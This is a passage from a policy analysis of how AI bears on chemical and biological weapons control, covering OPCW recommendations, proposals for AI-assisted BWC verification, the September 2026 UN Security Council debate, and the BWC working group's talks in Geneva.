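The group still wants the OPCW to act, and suggests that it contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse, work with AI developers and scientific journals, and keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software. Staff could then encourage those companies to verify their users, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. All of this relies on voluntary cooperation. The list would pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, which is the right priority. But some of these are open-source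 programs that people run on their own computers, and the developers can't start checking those users now.

Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The organisation can act on these without the cooperation of software companies.

- **Declarations.** Software would turn old and new declarations into searchable data, translate them and flag inconsistencies, with a person approving each record. If one country declared exporting more of a chemical than another declared importing, the mismatch would be easier to spot.
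- **Detection.** Chemists often identify a substance by comparing its spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint, with those of known substances. A newly designed molecule has no entry to compare. Models that predict spectra could supply one in advance.
- **Preparation.** AI could analyse satellite images before a mission and create simulated plants and accidents for training inspectors.

These are sensible uses, though they mostly improve checks on what governments have already declared. A satellite image might also reveal a suspicious undeclared site, but inspectors could usually enter it only if a state requested a challenge inspection.

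The OPCW would also need money and staff, since the group says it must hire data scientists and software engineers. The parties control the budget. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that the 2027 programme and budget were on the agenda of their annual conference in November 2026, the first under Director-General Sabrina Dallafior.

### Could AI check the BWC?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave no details, but analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, thought the remark was worth taking seriously because American officials had for decades given tepid and ambiguous answers to appeals for binding verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant", despite its accusations about American laboratories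 in Ukraine. Such praise commits Russia to little, but the two governments rarely agree on anything about this treaty.

Specialists are more doubtful about using AI to detect weapons programmes. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, describes proposals to do so as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. No government or UN body had yet used AI tools even for the routine reports that states make under the BWC.

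One difficulty is that the BWC gives an AI system little to analyse beyond its parties' annual reports, and a government with a secret programme would leave it out of those. Software could also search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for oddities, such as a military institute whose scientists suddenly stop publishing. Intelligence agencies already do this, and an international system would mainly make it possible to share the results.

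Getting governments to trust such a system would be harder than supplying it with data. A government accused on the basis of its output would ask who built it and how it reached its conclusion. Iran would be unlikely to accept an American model's findings, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese model's. Even a convincing alert would only be a reason to visit a laboratory, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do that. AI could help inspectors choose where to look, but states would first have to add inspections to the treaty.

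The SIPRI study is more optimistic about national regulators. Laboratories increasingly keep digital records of their stocks, their equipment and who enters which room, but inspectors still compare these records largely by hand and visit only occasionally. Drug manufacturers already use AI to flag anomalies in similar data. A government could use the same methods to monitor its own high-security laboratories without a new treaty, and could check its BWC report for contradictions before submitting it. The authors worry that poorer countries won't have the tools. A regulator is also unlikely to expose a programme run by its own government.

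### The argument over a new agreement

On 23 September 2026 France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an assessment that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke by video and asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

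According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei also proposed that states build systems to evaluate the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments. He said they should adopt common standards for testing models and notify each other of AI incidents that affect global security. He argued that bioterrorism and the loss of control over AI were serious enough to concern the Security Council, not only economic and technology ministries.

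Starting with biological weapons makes diplomatic sense because no government openly defends them. The ban alone would also require little change from AI companies, since Anthropic and its main rivals already forbid such use. The proposals on testing and incident reports would require more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, also told the meeting that countries need a shared way of reporting incidents.

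Others think existing law is sufficient and governments should carry it out. Bijl and colleagues hold that the BWC already covers hostile work with AI, and they want a better way of applying the treaty instead of a new definition. Smith and colleagues recommend using existing forums without creating parallel standards. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix stress that new mechanisms matter only if states have the money, expertise and political will to use them. The record of Resolution 1540 supports this caution, because a government that has not yet passed the laws the Security Council required in 2004 may not meet a second obligation on the same subject either.

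As a middle course, the BWC's parties could record a shared understanding of how the treaty applies to AI, as they did for artificially created agents in 2006, and set up a scientific advisory body. The comparison with chemical weapons makes a good case for such a body. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board and a technical staff, so it could commission a year's expert work on AI. The BWC has neither a board nor the staff to support one. An advisory body could not inspect anything, but it could tell delegates whether a new model or laboratory system had changed the risks, which most delegations can't judge alone. Neither step would need a new treaty that national parliaments had to ratify.

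Outside official talks, a working group convened by two research organisations, INHR/CNAS (2025), met specialists in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025 to prepare proposals for addressing serious risks without unduly restricting research.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, considers an agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published three weeks before Amodei's speech, sets out the conditions for one. The major powers would have to fear the same thing, as the Americans and Soviets did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that the danger needed action. Lewis sees no sign that China or Russia wants serious talks. The number of participants would also have to be small, which rules out starting at the United Nations. He warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow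 the United States down, and recalls that in conventional arms talks it used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis is convincing about the politics but less so about the weapons. He says biological weapons are easy to make and hard to use, and that nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car. But Japan's army used them in China during the Second World War, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the deadly attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. His claim that they are easy to make is also hard to reconcile with Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons. He is right that the risk of infecting one's own side deters armies, but it would not deter a group that did not care about that risk.

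The American government objects to global regulation in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should share best practices so that countries can build their own expertise. This fits awkwardly with Trump's offer of a year earlier. An international verification system needs an institution to run it and states that agree to be inspected, and an administration this wary of global bodies would have to accept both, even though using AI to enforce an existing treaty is arguably different from regulating AI.

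China supports binding checks on biological weapons but is suspicious of American controls on technology. In November 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a legally binding protocol to the BWC with an effective verification mechanism, much like the one that failed in 2001. China has also promoted the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists. At the Council, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and urged countries to promote open-source AI. Verification and open-source AI conflict somewhat, because once anyone can download a model, inspectors cannot find out who is using it or for what.

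Lewis may underestimate how much the two governments already agree about the danger, at least in biology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that AI and other new technologies make biological weapons easier to acquire, and American officials say much the same. But the two governments have not agreed on who should do the checking.

France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should set its own controls on AI and that any dialogue must be between governments and by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. The Security Council is unlikely to create a regulator because the United States and Russia both oppose global controls and each holds a veto.

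A smaller agreement between Washington and Beijing looks more plausible. Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. An attempted biological attack using a model would presumably qualify.

### What a new ban would add

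A rule against using AI to develop biological weapons would repeat a duty that parties to the BWC already have. Its wording would determine whether it added anything.

A new agreement could settle when development begins by stating that deliberately using a model to design a biological weapon is a breach, even if nobody makes the agent. It could also forbid states from giving "anyone" AI help with a biological weapon, which would close the gap in the BWC's ban on assistance. Resolution 1540 already covers state support to private weapon makers, so the second rule's main value would be to state the ban clearly.

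The agreement could also impose duties that no weapons treaty now contains, such as requiring governments to make AI companies test their models, keep records and report serious attempts at misuse. This would be the most useful addition, because the treaties leave open whether a state must require safeguards, but also the most controversial. A government that dislikes global regulation could easily sign a one-sentence ban but would probably object to a list of duties for its companies.

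A ban might reach countries outside the BWC, but only if they joined the ban. The Security Council could avoid that problem by passing a binding resolution, as it did with Resolution 1540, if no permanent member vetoed it.

Even a ban that added no legal duties could have some political value. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gave officials on both sides something to cite and build on, even though it was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. A joint statement on AI and biological weapons could do the same.

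A special rule for AI would carry the same risk as a new definition of biological weapons, because governments might read it as a limit on the BWC. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating that the rule confirms what the BWC already requires.

### What inspectors could examine

Amodei's speech left open what inspectors would look at. There are four main candidates, and the least informative is the AI model itself.

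An inspector given a model could test whether it answers dangerous questions. But a ban on using AI for weapons concerns what people do with a model, and finding dual-use knowledge in one proves nothing about intent. The inspectors would also need the dangerous answers to mark the test, and those could be stolen from them. A government could also show the inspectors one model while keeping another elsewhere. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that two copies are identical, but it can't rule out other copies.

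Computing records would be easier to check. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and their owners keep records of the work. Inspectors could use those records to check a limit on the size of training runs. But they would learn little about biological weapons, because such limits miss small biological design tools, and running a downloaded model takes little computing. The records would also show how much computing somebody used, but not what the model was for.

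Inspectors would learn more by reading a company's test results, trying its filters and examining accounts it had closed. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's cases of state-linked scientists, which came from the company's monitoring records. A small international team with a duty of confidentiality could have checked the evidence and perhaps asked the governments concerned for an explanation. The OPCW is a precedent, since its inspectors already handle chemical companies' commercial secrets.

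This approach would work best against terrorists and others who rely on commercial chatbots. It would miss a state that ran its own model, or an open-weight one, on its own servers. It would also raise difficult questions about customers' privacy, and the United States and China would each have to let foreigners see how their leading companies work.

Laboratories are the most promising place to look, because a biological weapon must exist physically at some point. Inspectors could compare a laboratory's stated purpose with its stocks, staff, equipment and funding, and AI could help them go through the records. Cloud laboratories would be a good place to start, because their customers' instructions are already digital and there seem to be few enough of these laboratories for an inspectorate to get to know each one.

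Visits would still produce ambiguous results. Lewis notes that earlier efforts to control biological weapons considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also be used to make such weapons. Checking from a distance is even less reliable. In 1998 the United States bombed a drug factory in Sudan, partly on the evidence of a soil sample. Lewis cites this as a mistake about biological weapons, although the United States claimed the factory was linked to nerve gas. Nobody had inspected the building first, and the evidence persuaded few outsiders.

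An agreement that inspectors could check would therefore deal mostly with companies and laboratories. The ban on using AI could be one sentence in it, but inspectors would spend their time on safety tests, customer checks and laboratory records. States could adopt many of those measures under the BWC, without a separate AI treaty, if they could agree to strengthen the BWC.

### The talks in Geneva

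The BWC's parties set up a working group at their 2022 review conference, with a mandate covering seven subjects, including verification and advances in science. The group can recommend "possible legally-binding measures", according to a UN (2026) summary. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, has said its main achievement was to end a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda.

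Progress since then has been slow. The group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and added an extra session in February 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or in informal meetings. The treaty's support staff provided that figure, which is reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a daily account by the independent observer Richard Guthrie.

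The percentage may overstate how close the outcome is, because delegates have left some of the hardest points until last. Stiefel and Essix report that technology transfers, the subject of the old dispute over export controls, remain deeply contested.

The draft would give the treaty the scientific advisory mechanism it lacks. A Review Group would discuss new developments in science, and an appointed Reporting Committee would write them up for the parties. In August, delegates settled which topics the Review Group would discuss and how the committee would fill vacancies. AI would be an obvious early topic.

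Delegates have agreed on most of a list of verification topics that future discussions might cover. Even if they adopt the whole report, they will have only a plan for discussing verification, with no inspectors and no duty to admit any. A system to check AI-related work in laboratories would require another negotiation after that.

The working group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to the UN's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). The group will then have spent 60 working days on its task over four years. Its report goes to the next review conference in 2027. The parties had not chosen the conference dates by August, according to CBW Events (2026). The conference could adopt the recommendations and a shared understanding about AI at the same time, but only by consensus.

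Bencini told delegates in August that he remained optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks many parties would then refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether to move some of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no clause on sharing technology to argue over. That might produce better ways of investigating an attack. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not help check whether a state was developing them, with or without AI.
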